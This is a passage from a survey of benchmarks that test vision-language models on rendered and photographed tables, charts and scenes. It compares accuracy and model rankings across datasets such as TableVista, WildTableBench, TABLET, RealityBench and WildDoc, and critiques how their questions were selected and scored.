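Reading a table differs from reading a chart because the values are already printed, so nobody has to judge the height of a bar or allow for a margin of error. The reader has to find the right cells, copy them correctly and often do some arithmetic. Table images are also easy to make, because a browser can display any table that exists as text. Huang and colleagues, who built WildTableBench from collected images, note that earlier tests relied largely on table text or on clean rendered images.

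### From markup to image

The sales table for products A and B looks like this in HTML, the markup language of web pages:

```html
<style>
  td, th { border: 1px solid #a2a9b1; padding: 5px 10px; }
  th { background: #eaecf0; }
</style>
<table>
  <tr><th></th><th>Q1</th><th>Q2</th><th>Q3</th><th>Q4</th></tr>
  <tr><th>A</th><td>42</td><td>55</td><td>38</td><td>61</td></tr>
  <tr><th>B</th><td>47</td><td>49</td><td>63</td><td>58</td></tr>
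</table>
```

The lower part holds the content, with one `tr` for each row, `th` for header cells and `td` for the rest. The upper part is the style sheet, which sets the borders, spacing and grey header background. A browser calculates the column widths and draws the table, and a script saves a screenshot. The answer to "By how much did B exceed A in Q3?" is still 25, taken from the stored text.

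For LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use, a compiler instead turns the source into a PDF, and another program converts the PDF into an image. Markdown, a simpler plain-text format, is usually converted to HTML first.

*TableVQA-Bench* (2024) takes tables from WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, two older sets of questions and statements about Wikipedia tables in text form. It applies Wikipedia's style sheet to the HTML so that the images look like the original pages. Because developers may have collected images from Wikipedia for training, it also renders the WikiTableQuestions tables in a different style. This changes how the tables look but not what they contain, so a model that learned the facts from Wikipedia's text could answer either version from memory.

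Another part of the test uses table images cropped from the annual reports of Fortune 500 companies. These tables and their questions differ from those in the rendered part, so a gap in scores between the two parts would not show the effect of rendering.

### What rendering keeps and what it loses

A researcher who renders a table can vary its style alone while keeping the words, numbers, row and column order, question and answer the same, as with generated charts. The losses occur at two stages.

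Tables first lose information before they are rendered, because dataset makers usually reduce them to plain rows of text, which drops background colours, flags and photographs. Ordinary Markdown also cannot represent merged cells. If a company marks its loss-making quarters in red, a question about the red cells cannot be answered from the rendered version. For *TABLET*, Alonso, Miranda and colleagues (2025) wrote 306 questions that depend on such details, for example "What model is the red car in the table?" They discarded any question that a reader could answer from a re-rendered copy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 42.4% of the 306 questions correctly.

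The second stage is the display. The browser produces a sharp, upright image with nothing around it, whereas the images people share may be blurred, tilted, compressed or partly covered. Test-makers can imitate these defects. For *Lost in Translation and Noise* (2025), researchers designed more than 40 style sheets, from academic tables to dark-mode screens, and made several damaged copies of each clean image. Their software rotated, skewed and blurred the copies, added speckles, scan lines and shadows, and recorded which changes it made to each copy. Adding defects cannot restore a colour or photograph lost at the first stage.

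### One question in ten versions

*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how display alone affects accuracy. It has 3,000 problems, which annotators made with GPT-5's help by reworking tables and questions from 14 public datasets. A program then produced ten versions of each problem. Four differ only in style: a web page, a LaTeX table, a spreadsheet and a random theme. Four are damaged copies of the web page version, and two put the question inside the image with the table. The table below shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the versions when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

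| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 73.6 | 55.5 |
| LaTeX table | 72.2 | 54.5 |
| Spreadsheet | 71.9 | 54.5 |
| Web page, cut into separate blocks | 68.8 | 50.5 |
| Web page, some cells hidden | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Screen capture, with the question in the image | 69.4 | 57.4 |
| Simulated photo of the screen capture | 67.3 | 54.0 |

Style hardly affected the scores. Hiding cells raised them by 11 and 16 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to less clutter. But annotators had checked that the remaining cells were enough to answer the question, so a model could rule out every hidden cell, which may partly explain the higher scores.

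The program made the simulated photo by adding perspective distortion and moiré patterns (the ripples in photographs of screens) to the screen capture, so the two images form a matched pair. From the capture to the photo, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points, Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 3.4, and Gemma 4 26B, one of the weaker models, lost nearly nine. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to compare 15.2 for men with 11.8 for women and then look up another value for the lower group. In the simulated photo it read 11.8 as 15.8, chose men and gave the wrong value, although its reasoning was otherwise sound.

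These are small costs, but the distortion came from software, and a real photograph can also have glare, poor focus and curled paper.

We can check the order of the models with the rank correlation from the previous section. The figures below cover the ten models that did best on the web page version.

| Versions compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| Web page and LaTeX table | 0.98 |
| Web page and screen capture | 0.35 |
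| Screen capture and simulated photo | 0.98 |

Moving the question into the image changed the models' ranking a great deal, while a new style and simulated camera damage changed it little. With the question in the image, Gemma 4 31B fell by 13 points and GPT-5.4 mini by ten, while all four Qwen models among the ten rose, one by only 0.1 points. For someone choosing a model to work from screenshots, where the question appears may matter more than how realistic the table looks.

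Most of the errors in these tests occurred because the models had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5.4's average over the ten versions rose from 72.1% to 95.6% when it could reason before answering. The small Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 43.8%, while a variant trained to reason averaged 86.0%. Scores without reasoning therefore measure mental arithmetic more than the ability to read the image.

### The same tables as text and as images

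A low score on a table image could come from trouble reading the image or trouble answering the question. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models the same 700 questions, drawn from five existing datasets, about the same tables as HTML, LaTeX and Markdown text and as an image rendered from each. An answer had to match the ground truth exactly after light tidying. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the HTML versions.

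| Model | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1 | 53.4 |

Of the 13 vision-language models, seven did better with a table's HTML text and six with its image. The difference was two questions out of 700 for Gemini 3 Flash and 20 for GPT-5.2. The source of the image also mattered little, as GPT-5.2 scored 54.5% on LaTeX images and 56.1% on Markdown images. Strong models, then, read a clean image of a table about as well as they read its text.

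The absolute scores are much less informative, because Ahsan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to select the questions. Both models answered every candidate question from each of the three images, which gave six attempts per question. Ahsan and colleagues labelled a question hard if at most three attempts succeeded and easy otherwise, then chose 350 of each. If the two models answer the same way again, their average must be between 0% and 50% on the hard half and between 67% and 100% on the easy half. Their overall average on images must therefore be between 33% and 75%, however hard or easy tables are in general. The average they scored was 60%.

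This selection also makes comparisons with other models less reliable. GPT-5.2 beat Qwen3-VL-8B by only four points on the images, but GPT-5.2's own mistakes helped to decide which questions counted as hard. As with Chartography, this kind of screening favours models that took no part in it. The selection may also overstate the gap between GPT-5.2's scores on images and on text. This would happen if hard questions were rarer among the 6,097 candidates than in the final set, because the final set would then have too many questions on which GPT-5.2 happened to misread an image.

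Ahsan and colleagues also asked about the structure of the tables, and here the rendering did make a difference. GPT-5.2 gave the correct number of rows and columns for 32.9% of HTML images, 57.7% of LaTeX images and 80.3% of Markdown images. Gemini 3 Flash scored almost zero on all three. It was right at least 94.9% of the time when asked about columns alone but at most 6.5% of the time when asked about rows alone, probably because it counted the header as a row and the answer key did not. A similar convention decided which cell counted as the first. Once the instructions said that headers did not count, GPT-5.2's score on that question rose by 84 points and Gemini's by 95, so an exact answer computed from markup can still depend on a rule the model was not given.

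### Tables that people posted online

*TABVERSE* measures how much worse models do when given a table as a clean image instead of text. It contains no scans or photographs, as Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show how well models handle the tables people actually share. Huang and colleagues collected such tables for WildTableBench by searching sites such as Reddit and Pinterest for phrases like "train timetable" and "nutrition label". The 402 images include screenshots, scans and photographs. One of the 928 questions, about a train schedule, is on how many days in 2025 a passenger could take the scenic ride between 5 and 7 p.m. The correct answer is 26, but Gemini 3 Pro gave 18, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 4 and GPT-5.2 gave 2.

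Of the 21 models, only Gemini 3 Pro got more than half of the questions right. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the leading models.

| Model | All questions | Colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.9 | 55.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.9 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7 | 20.8 |

The eight best models all scored lowest on colour, one of five question categories. They had more trouble using colours than naming them. Kimi K2.5 named a colour correctly 66.7% of the time but counted coloured cells correctly only 27.5% of the time. The 66.7% is rough, because the published percentages imply only about 18 colour-naming questions. A test that renders tables from plain text cannot include colour questions.

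The gaps between these scores and those on rendered tables vary too much, from eight points to 71, to measure the effect of realism alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored 16 points lower on WildTableBench than on *TABVERSE*'s HTML images, GPT-5.2 scored eight points lower and Qwen3-VL-8B 40 points lower. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 86.0% on *TableVista* and 14.7% on WildTableBench.

Too much else changed between the rendered tables and the real ones to tell whether scores carry over. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove images whose tables were too simple, then had people discard low-quality images, which left complicated tables that are still reasonably legible. The questions were also meant to need more than a simple lookup. Of the 643 questions for which they report the number of cells needed, only 43 could be answered from a single cell. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.7% of those right,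 compared with 57.3% of the questions that needed more than 30 cells.

Size probably explains some of the gap too. Huang and colleagues asked models to retrieve 2,489 cells from 50 spreadsheet images. Accuracy was generally highest near the top left and fell towards the lower rows and the columns further right. *TableVQA-Bench* excludes tables with more than 50 rows, and the tables in *TableVista* average about 15 rows and seven columns. A test-maker could render much larger tables without making them any more realistic.

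WildTableBench has no clean, rendered versions of its tables for comparison. Someone could type the 402 tables into HTML, colours included, render them cleanly and ask the same 928 questions. The difference in scores would measure the effect of the original images. Without this comparison, WildTableBench shows that models made many mistakes on complicated tables that people had shared, but not how much of the difficulty came from how the tables looked.

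The scores are also getting old. Huang and colleagues' leaderboard listed the same 21 models in May 2026, and laboratories have since released several generations of stronger models. Newer models quickly improved on the first Chartography results and may well do much better here too.

### Real content in rendered images

For *MMTABREAL*, Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues (2025) gathered 500 tables that people had made for other purposes and wrote 4,021 questions about them. The tables contain an average of 24 pictures each, such as flags, club badges, faces and small charts. But the team rebuilt scanned tables by hand, fixed their alignment and removed poor images. They made pictures of whole tables by rendering the HTML in a browser. The tables therefore have real content but are rendered, much as PlotQA's charts are generated from real data.

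When GPT-4o mini was given the tables as images, its exact-match accuracy was 38.6% to 49.0%, depending on the question type. On a sample of 393 questions, people scored 75.8% to 84.2%. Qwen3-VL, the newest model tested, scored 29.5% to 41.2%.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from recognizing the pictures. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced each picture with a written description, such as the name of the club on a badge, and gave the models the table as text, GPT-4o mini's scores rose by 12 to 19 points on the three question types they compared. The text prompts, unlike the image prompts, also included a worked example, which may explain part of the gain. People struggled with the pictures too, and their most common error was failing to identify one, since they could not search for it. A low score can therefore mean that a reader did not recognize a face or a badge, even if they can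 read tables.

Trivedi and colleagues also report lower scores than on *MMTabQA*, an older set that adds pictures to existing text tables, and they take this as a sign that real tables are harder. But the scores they compare come from different models. On whole-table images, for instance, GPT-4o scored 58.6% on the older set, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 46.7% on the newer one. The 12-point drop combines the change of tables with the change of model.

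### Original pages and re-rendered copies

Alonso and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of appearance. Their dataset contains two million tables, 88% of them with their original look. Most of these are from Wikipedia. For each Wikipedia table in an older text dataset, they used Wikipedia's archive to find the article from the time the table was collected, then took a browser screenshot of the table that best matched the text copy. Where no table matched closely enough, they rendered the text copy.

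They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on original screenshots and on re-rendered copies, before and after extra training on about 239,000 examples with one kind of image or the other. Each figure is the score on originals minus the score on copies, so a negative number means that the originals were harder. The first three rows are in percentage points of accuracy. HiTab, whose tables have headers in several layers, is scored by F1 out of 100.

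| Test | Untrained | Trained on copies | Trained on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | −11.0 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| WikiTableQuestions | −6.9 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| InfoTabs | −4.6 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| HiTab | −8.6 | −17.5 | −10.4 |

The untrained model was 5 to 11 points less accurate on the originals. This is the best available estimate of how much a page's appearance lowers a model's accuracy, and it is much smaller than the gaps between WildTableBench and the rendered tests.

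Alonso and colleagues describe the loss as 28.9 percentage points, but that number is an average of relative changes across three kinds of score. HiTab has a third of the weight, and its score fell from 11.1 to 2.5, a relative drop of 77%, which accounts for about 26 of the 28.9. The three accuracy tests alone show a relative drop of about 11%.

After training on copies, the accuracy gap between copies and originals nearly disappeared, but not always because scores on originals improved. On WikiTableQuestions the training did carry over to originals, where the score rose from 50.8% to 56.4% while the score on copies barely moved, from 57.7% to 58.3%. On InfoTabs, which was not part of the training, both scores fell by more than ten points, to about 52%. On TabFact the gap narrowed because one score rose and the other fell.

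Training on originals instead of copies gave mixed results even when the test images were also originals. It raised the HiTab score from 16.0 to 24.7, made no real difference on WikiTableQuestions and lowered accuracy on TabFact from 65.5% to 63.7%. (The paper's text swaps HiTab and TabFact relative to its results table.) Training on both kinds of image gave the best result on all four tests, but that training set was also about 55% larger.

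The low resolution used in training may have limited what the model could learn from the tables' original appearance. The published settings cap each image at 50,176 pixels, the area of a 224-by-224 square. In a square that size, each row of a 20-row table is about 11 pixels high, barely enough for legible text.

The pairs are not perfectly matched either. The team accepted a table from the archived page if its text was at least 70% similar to the dataset's copy, so some originals may have different rows or values. A model could therefore read an original correctly and still be marked wrong, because the answers come from the dataset. This can hardly have lowered scores much on WikiTableQuestions, where the trained models lost only about two points on the originals. On HiTab it might explain some of the gap that remained even after training on originals.

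The untrained model's scores also vary with the set-up. It scores 59.4% on TabFact in this comparison, but 73.9% in another table in the same paper, with mostly original images. Different instructions or a different selection of questions could explain the gap, but it is larger than the effect of appearance. Repeating the comparison with current models would be more useful than a finer analysis of these numbers.

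In *Visual-TableQA*, Lompo and Haraoui (2025) had language models generate 2,500 LaTeX tables and 6,000 questions for under $100, and they report that models trained on this data improved on outside benchmarks. That improvement is evidence about tables found in the world only if the outside benchmarks include such tables, and many table benchmarks consist of rendered images.

The originals in *TABLET* are also browser screenshots, as sharp and upright as the copies. The comparison covers the styling and pictures of Wikipedia pages, but not the blur, glare and cropping of a photographed table.

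## Do generated images tell us anything about photographs?

Researchers sometimes use generated charts and tables to study a general ability, such as counting, comparing sizes, admitting doubt or rejecting a false statement in the prompt. Extending the results to photographs is a bigger step than extending them to collected charts, which are still charts. A model that miscounts the coloured points in a scatterplot would not necessarily miscount the sheep in a photograph of a field.

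Generated images may tell us something about photographs, because a model processes both with the same image encoder and language model, and a fault in either component could affect its answers on both. Whether a model says it can't tell probably depends more on how its developers trained it to reply than on the kind of picture.

### What photographs demand and charts do not

A chart is flat, upright and evenly lit. Its marks rarely hide one another, and a taller bar always covers more pixels. In a photograph, a shadow can change the colour of half a car, one sheep can stand behind another, and a distant tower can look shorter than a nearby lamp post. The model also has to recognize the sheep, whereas a chart's legend names every series.

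Even a model's general habits of reply depend partly on what it detects in an image. Suppose a user asks about something that is not in the picture, and the model objects 90% of the time when it detects the absence. If it detects a missing product in 95% of charts but a missing dog in only 60% of photographs, it objects in 85.5% of the charts (0.9 × 0.95) and 54% of the photographs (0.9 × 0.6). The chart test would greatly overstate how often the model objects with photographs, even though it objects at the same rate in both cases once it detects the absence.

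Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, found an error that an ordinary chart could not reveal. They rendered scenes of solar-panel installation and car repair in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and asked 26 vision-language models about them. One question was whether a tape measure was leaning. When the tape was within five degrees of upright relative to the panel, the models answered that it was tilted 75% of the time, and this error became more common as the camera was rotated further. The models were judging tilt relative to the edges of the image instead of the panel. In a chart both methods give the same answer, because the axes run parallel to the image edges.

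### Scores can shift in either direction

Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, built SalBench from two existing sets of images in which one item stands out. The first has 2,514 generated grids of similar marks, each with one mark that differs in colour, size or orientation. The second has 2,001 photographs of similar objects, each with one that differs from the rest. Models had to name the feature that made the item different. The table gives F-measure scores out of 100 for five of the 18 models, tested without worked examples in the prompt.

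| Model | Generated grids | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 88.8 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 86.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.7 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 16.3 | 24.5 |

All but one of the 18 models did better on the grids, the five strongest by 36 to 47 points. The exception, LLaVA 1.6, was probably not reading the grids at all. A program that always chose the same one of the three answers would score about 17.

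The large gaps don't measure the effect of photographs alone, because the two tasks differ. For the grids, models chose among three features, and exactly one was right. For the photographs, they chose among seven, including vaguer ones such as "pattern" and "location", and several could be right at once. A model that saw the odd object could still lose marks by leaving out a feature. All the models are also several generations old.

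*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) compares 50 photographs of Montreal streets with 50 artificial street scenes made with Stable Diffusion XL, an AI image generator. Twelve residents and seven models described the scenes on 30 dimensions, from seating and lighting to overall impression. Every model agreed with the residents more on the photographs than on the artificial scenes, and the models ranked in the same order on both. The two sets show different places, so the artificial scenes may have been harder to describe. The residents' consensus is also a rough standard, because it rests on only 230 completed forms for 100 images.

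The quality of the image generator matters a great deal. For *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed models a picture of an item, such as a food or a sport, and asked which region it came from. To check their generated images, they compared accuracy on 100 facts using pictures that annotators had found on the web and pictures from two versions of Google's Gemini image generator. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

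| Model | Web images | Newer generator | Older generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83 | 81 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 78 | 76 | 55 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 68 | 67 | 47 |

The average gap from the web images was 1.7 points for the newer generator and 21.3 for the older one. Tan and colleagues conclude that the newer images are a valid substitute for real ones. That seems fair for this kind of question, although a test of 100 facts is too small to rule out a gap of several points. The prompts also named the region to depict, so the generator may have added typical scenery or clothing that made the region easier to guess. This could have hidden a loss of realism elsewhere in the picture.

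A plotting script draws exactly what its table contains, but an image generator may not draw what it was asked to draw. Three annotators checked 500 of these pictures, and a majority judged that 27 did not show the intended subject.

Real images can also raise a score because models answer from background knowledge instead of the image. Hou, Giledereli and colleagues tested nine models in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (2024), using generated diagrams with arrows placed at random between items and 1,001 real diagrams such as food webs. On average, the models recognized which items were connected 58.9% of the time in the generated diagrams. On the real diagrams, they scored 68.7% on questions that drew on background knowledge, such as which animal is not a predator of krill, and 60.0% on questions that did not.

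Most of the advantage of real diagrams therefore came from what the models had learned in training. When Hou and colleagues removed every arrow from a food web, GPT-4o still gave the same answers. Photographs offer similar help, since a model can predict the colour of a fire hydrant without using the image. A lower score on generated images can sometimes be the better measure of a model's visual ability.

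### Agreement between rendered scenes and photographs

Comparing rendered and photographed versions of the same scene removes many of these complications. Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025), in *BYO-Eval*, rendered chessboards with one to eight pieces, then recreated 80 of the scenes with real pieces and photographed them. Eight models counted the pieces in both versions. For six of them, the correlation between results on the rendered scenes and on the photographs was above 0.99. The other two were versions of the small open model Gemma 3, with correlations of 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.64 for the 12-billion one.

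Arnould and colleagues computed these correlations separately for each model. They averaged the model's counts for each number of pieces and compared the eight averages from the rendered scenes with the eight from the photographs. A high correlation means that the two sets of averages rose together. A model that counted every rendered board correctly but saw one extra piece in every photograph would have a perfect correlation of 1, even though its accuracy would fall from 100% to zero. The result is a good sign for rendered chessboards, but it does not show that accuracy carries over to photographs.

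In the same study, GPT-4.1 tended to count slightly too many chess pieces and too few playing cards, which is a reason to doubt that counting is a single ability. With 10 to 15 cards on the table, its counts were more than one card short on average. Cards can overlap, and in the poker scenes some lie in the middle of the table and others in front of the players. If a model overcounts in one rendered game and undercounts in another, its errors on a scatterplot are a poor guide to its errors on a photograph of a flock of sheep.

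*RealityBench* comes closer to what someone choosing a model needs, because it compares models with one another. Perrault and colleagues built the faults of phone cameras into their rendered images, with missed focus in 15% of frames and hand shake in another 15%. They then found or took photographs for three of their questions:

| Question | Real test material |
|---|---|
| What does the tape measure read? | 133 readings from 84 photographs |
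| Which side of the car is in view? | 117 photographs |
| How severe is the damage? | 63 photographs |

Twenty-two models answered all three questions on both kinds of image. The rank correlations between the two ran from 0.63 to 0.79, and the lowest was for damage. The question about the tape was the hardest and the one about the side of the car the easiest on both. Perrault and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that compares model rankings on a rendered test with rankings on real photographs of the same task.

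The photographs come with the same question as the rendered images but show different scenes. The tape-measure photographs, for example, show laptops, tables and a car battery instead of solar panels. That makes the agreement a little more impressive, because the ranking held across a change of object as well as medium. The lower figure for damage may be partly noise. With 63 photographs, a score near 60% has a standard error of about six points, which is enough to reorder models of similar strength. One person also rated the severity of the damage in the real photographs.

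As mentioned earlier, the generated videos in *SYNCR* ranked models in much the same order as two tasks on real footage did. Most of the 17 open models were near the level of guessing on much of *SYNCR*, so only part of the test can account for the agreement. Its published scores allow a check on the real-footage task about events over time:

| Part of *SYNCR* | Range of scores (%) | ρ with real footage |
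|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight tasks | 23.8 to 37.5 | 0.86 |
| Putting shuffled clips in order | 21.6 to 66.8 | 0.87 |
| Finding the fastest object | 17.2 to 29.8 | −0.24 |

The ordering task alone ranks the models as well as the whole test does. The speed task doesn't help, because every model scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. A whole generated test can therefore correlate with performance on real footage even if some of its tasks don't predict it.

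### Strong models tend to lead on everything

Two tests can rank models similarly just because some models are better at nearly everything. This common-factor objection, raised earlier about chart tests, also applies to all of these correlations.

If two tests have only general strength in common, the correlation between them is the product of their separate correlations with general strength. Two tests that each correlate with it at 0.85 would correlate with each other at about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), which is within the range that Perrault and colleagues found for rendered images and photographs.

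Evidence for a common factor is plentiful. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), every pair among six major benchmarks correlated positively, though the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of those correlations may be based on as few as five models.

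Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, measured the effect for vision. They compared the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial skill, such as judging depth, pointing at objects and following a video through a building. The average rank correlation between two of these benchmarks was 0.487. A single component explained 55.2% of the variation and ranked the models in nearly the same order as a general measure built from nine other benchmarks (ρ = 0.95). When they controlled for that general measure, the average correlation fell to 0.250, so about half of the agreement between the spatial benchmarks came from general model strength.

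*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports a more striking case. Its visual test, adapted from tests of human cognition, has 20 parts, and one of them correlated at 0.96 with a benchmark of medical questions. This was the highest of 260 correlations, so a high value is unsurprising, and it's hard to believe that the two tests share a specific skill.

In SalBench, the rank correlation between models' scores on the generated grids and on the photographs is about 0.72 across all 18 models. Most of this correlation comes from five models that lead on both: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B, NVLM-D-72B and Molmo-72B. Among the other 13, the correlation is only 0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation.

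Researchers can try to remove the common factor by adjusting for a measure of general strength. *SYNCR* adjusts for the number of parameters, which lowers its correlations by less than 0.1. But size is a poor measure of strength. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision averaged 25.2% on *SYNCR*, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 32.9%. Adjusting for size would therefore leave much of the difference in general strength between these two models.

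### From charts to photographs

All of these studies compare artificial scenes, videos or diagrams with real ones. None compares charts with photographs, and nobody seems to have published a study that runs the same probe on the same models with charts, tables and photographs. The available evidence on this step comes from studies designed for other purposes.

Perrault and colleagues sorted their questions into three groups: reading text, making judgements about the scene, and measuring with a tape. Across the 26 models, scores for reading and judgement had a rank correlation of only 0.23, which was not statistically significant, and judgement and measurement correlated at 0.61. Answering questions about a table mostly involves reading printed text, so a score on rendered tables may reveal little about how well a model judges a scene.

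That inference needs some caution because the models scored 90% or more on eight of the ten reading questions, which leaves little difference between them to correlate. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.23 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6.

Measuring with a tape is the photographic task most like reading a bar against an axis, because both require the model to find where an edge meets a scale. In the rendered images, the models read the tape to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time on average, and the best model did so 36% of the time. Yang and Chen found that GPT-5.5's estimates of a single line's length on a blank background were almost exactly proportional to the true length. Together, the results show that near-perfect judgement of length on clean images is compatible with poor measurement in a cluttered scene. They don't measure how much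 accuracy is lost between a drawing and a scene, because the two tests use different scales and marking rules.

Results can change even between a rendered table and a chart of the same data, which are far more alike than a chart and a photograph. *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) gave three models scientific claims to check against data shown as a table or as one of four kinds of chart. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right 80.9% of the time with tables and between 61.1% and 69.1% with charts. Of the two smaller models, InternVL3-8B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on tables, by 69.1% to 67.5%, but did worse on the basic charts, with 56.2% to Qwen's 66.0%.

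There is even less evidence on admitting doubt and rejecting false prompts. Of these studies, only Mushkani's has any data on doubt. Several models answered "Not applicable" more often than the residents did when giving their overall impression of a street. But the models had instructions to use that label whenever the evidence was unclear, while the residents had a separate option, "Cannot judge". Mushkani compares photographs with artificial scenes only on agreement with the residents, so the study doesn't show whether the models abstained more often on one kind of image than on the other.

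## How can results on the two kinds of image be cross-checked?

The most direct check on a generated test is to run the same models on collected images or photographs and compare the scores. How much this shows depends on what else changed besides the images. The table lists five designs for this comparison, starting with the one that reveals least about the cause of a gap in scores.

| Design | What stays the same | What else could cause a gap |
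|---|---|---|
| A separate collected test | The models | Data, questions, difficulty, answer key, marking rule |
| A collected subset inside the same test | Models, prompts, marking rule | Data, difficulty, answer key, mix of questions |
| Matched pairs, drawn in two ways | Also the data and the question | Any of several design features, mistakes in copying the data |
| The same image, printed or displayed and then photographed | Also the chart's design | Light, angle or paper, unless varied separately |
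| The same image with simulated damage | Everything except one kind of damage | Little, if the answer is still legible |

This order reflects control only. Simulated damage isolates a cause best, but only real photographs can show whether the simulation left something out.

Using a separate collected test takes the least work, because sets such as ChartQA already exist. But if a model scores 85% on a generated set and 60% on ChartQA, any of the causes in the first row could account for the 25-point difference. Including a collected subset in the same test, as CRBench does, removes some of these causes, but the collected charts may still be harder and their answer key worse. Test-makers can make the two parts more alike by using the same chart types and question types in both, but the data will still differ unless they make matched pairs of collected and generated images.

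### Matched pairs: infographics and plain charts

*InfoChartQA* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 5,642 infographic charts with a plain chart generated from the same data. The infographics, which combine data with icons, flags and other illustrations, come from 11 platforms, including Pinterest and Statista. Few came with their data, so Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each copied the values from the image into a table. The team kept the tables on which the two models agreed, and people annotated the rest. Plotting libraries then drew each table as a plain chart.

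A program used templates to generate 55,091 questions about values, ranks, trends and other facts, and the team asked the same questions about both charts in each pair. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the 20 models and for people, who answered a tenth of the questions.

| Reader | Infographic | Plain chart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.4 | 96.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
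| OpenAI o4-mini | 79.4 | 94.6 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 81.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 78.5 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 39.8 | 47.0 | 7.2 |

All 20 models did worse on the infographics, by about 15 points on average. Scores changed much less when Jiang and colleagues rebuilt charts and kept the original design, so the designer's additions seem to matter more than whether code drew the chart.

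To test this explanation, Xie and colleagues chose 300 richly illustrated infographics and erased the illustrations step by step. With all the illustrations gone, GPT-4.1 and the small chart model TinyChart were about as accurate as they were on plain charts. In another experiment, on 200 images, moving the bars, labels and annotations out of position lowered each model's accuracy by about three points. Removing objects that blocked the data raised TinyChart's accuracy by three points and GPT-4.1's by less than one, a gain small enough to be chance.

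Pairs made this way can exaggerate the gap, because the answers come from the copied tables. If both models misread a 38 as 33, the plain chart and the answer key will both have 33. A correct reading is then marked right on the plain chart but wrong on the infographic. In a check of 500 infographics, more than 95% of the tables the models agreed on were correct, so a few errors of this kind may remain. These errors can't explain much of the 15-point gap, because they would also have lowered people's scores on the infographics.

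### The same page, printed and photographed

A photograph of a printed chart keeps its design as well as its data. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CharXiv, built *WildDoc* by printing pages from three existing tests: DocVQA (scanned documents), ChartQA and TableVQA-Bench. They photographed each page four times, varying the location, light and angle, the state of the paper (creased, wrinkled or bent) and effects such as shadow and blur. Inspectors checked that each photograph still showed the answer and had failures retaken. According to the preprint, taking the more than 12,000 images cost about $5,000 over two months, and checking them cost another $500.

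The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 20 models.

| Model | Charts, original | Charts, photographed | Tables, original | Tables, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 89.1 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5 | 66.5 | 83.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 37.1 | 82.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3 | 30.6 | 80.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 30.3 | 75.7 | 54.4 |

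People scored 98.1% on the original scans and 97.2% on the photographs, so the photographs were legible. But that check used 1,000 questions, all from DocVQA. The largest losses were on charts, for which there are no human scores.

The chart results may also reflect differences in scoring. GPT-4o lost 56 points on charts but only 21 on tables, which is odd because tables usually have more small print. The appendix to *WildDoc* defines accuracy as an exact match, while ChartQA normally allows a 5% margin for numbers. If the original scores used the margin and the scores on photographed charts didn't, some of the drop comes from the stricter scoring.

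Wang and colleagues also report how often a model answered a question correctly from all four photographs. GPT-4o did so for 20.6% of chart questions. If it had a 30.3% chance of success on each photograph, independent of the others, it would have been right on all four less than 1% of the time (0.303⁴). Some questions were therefore much easier than others however the page was photographed, so new pages would add more information than more photographs of the same pages.

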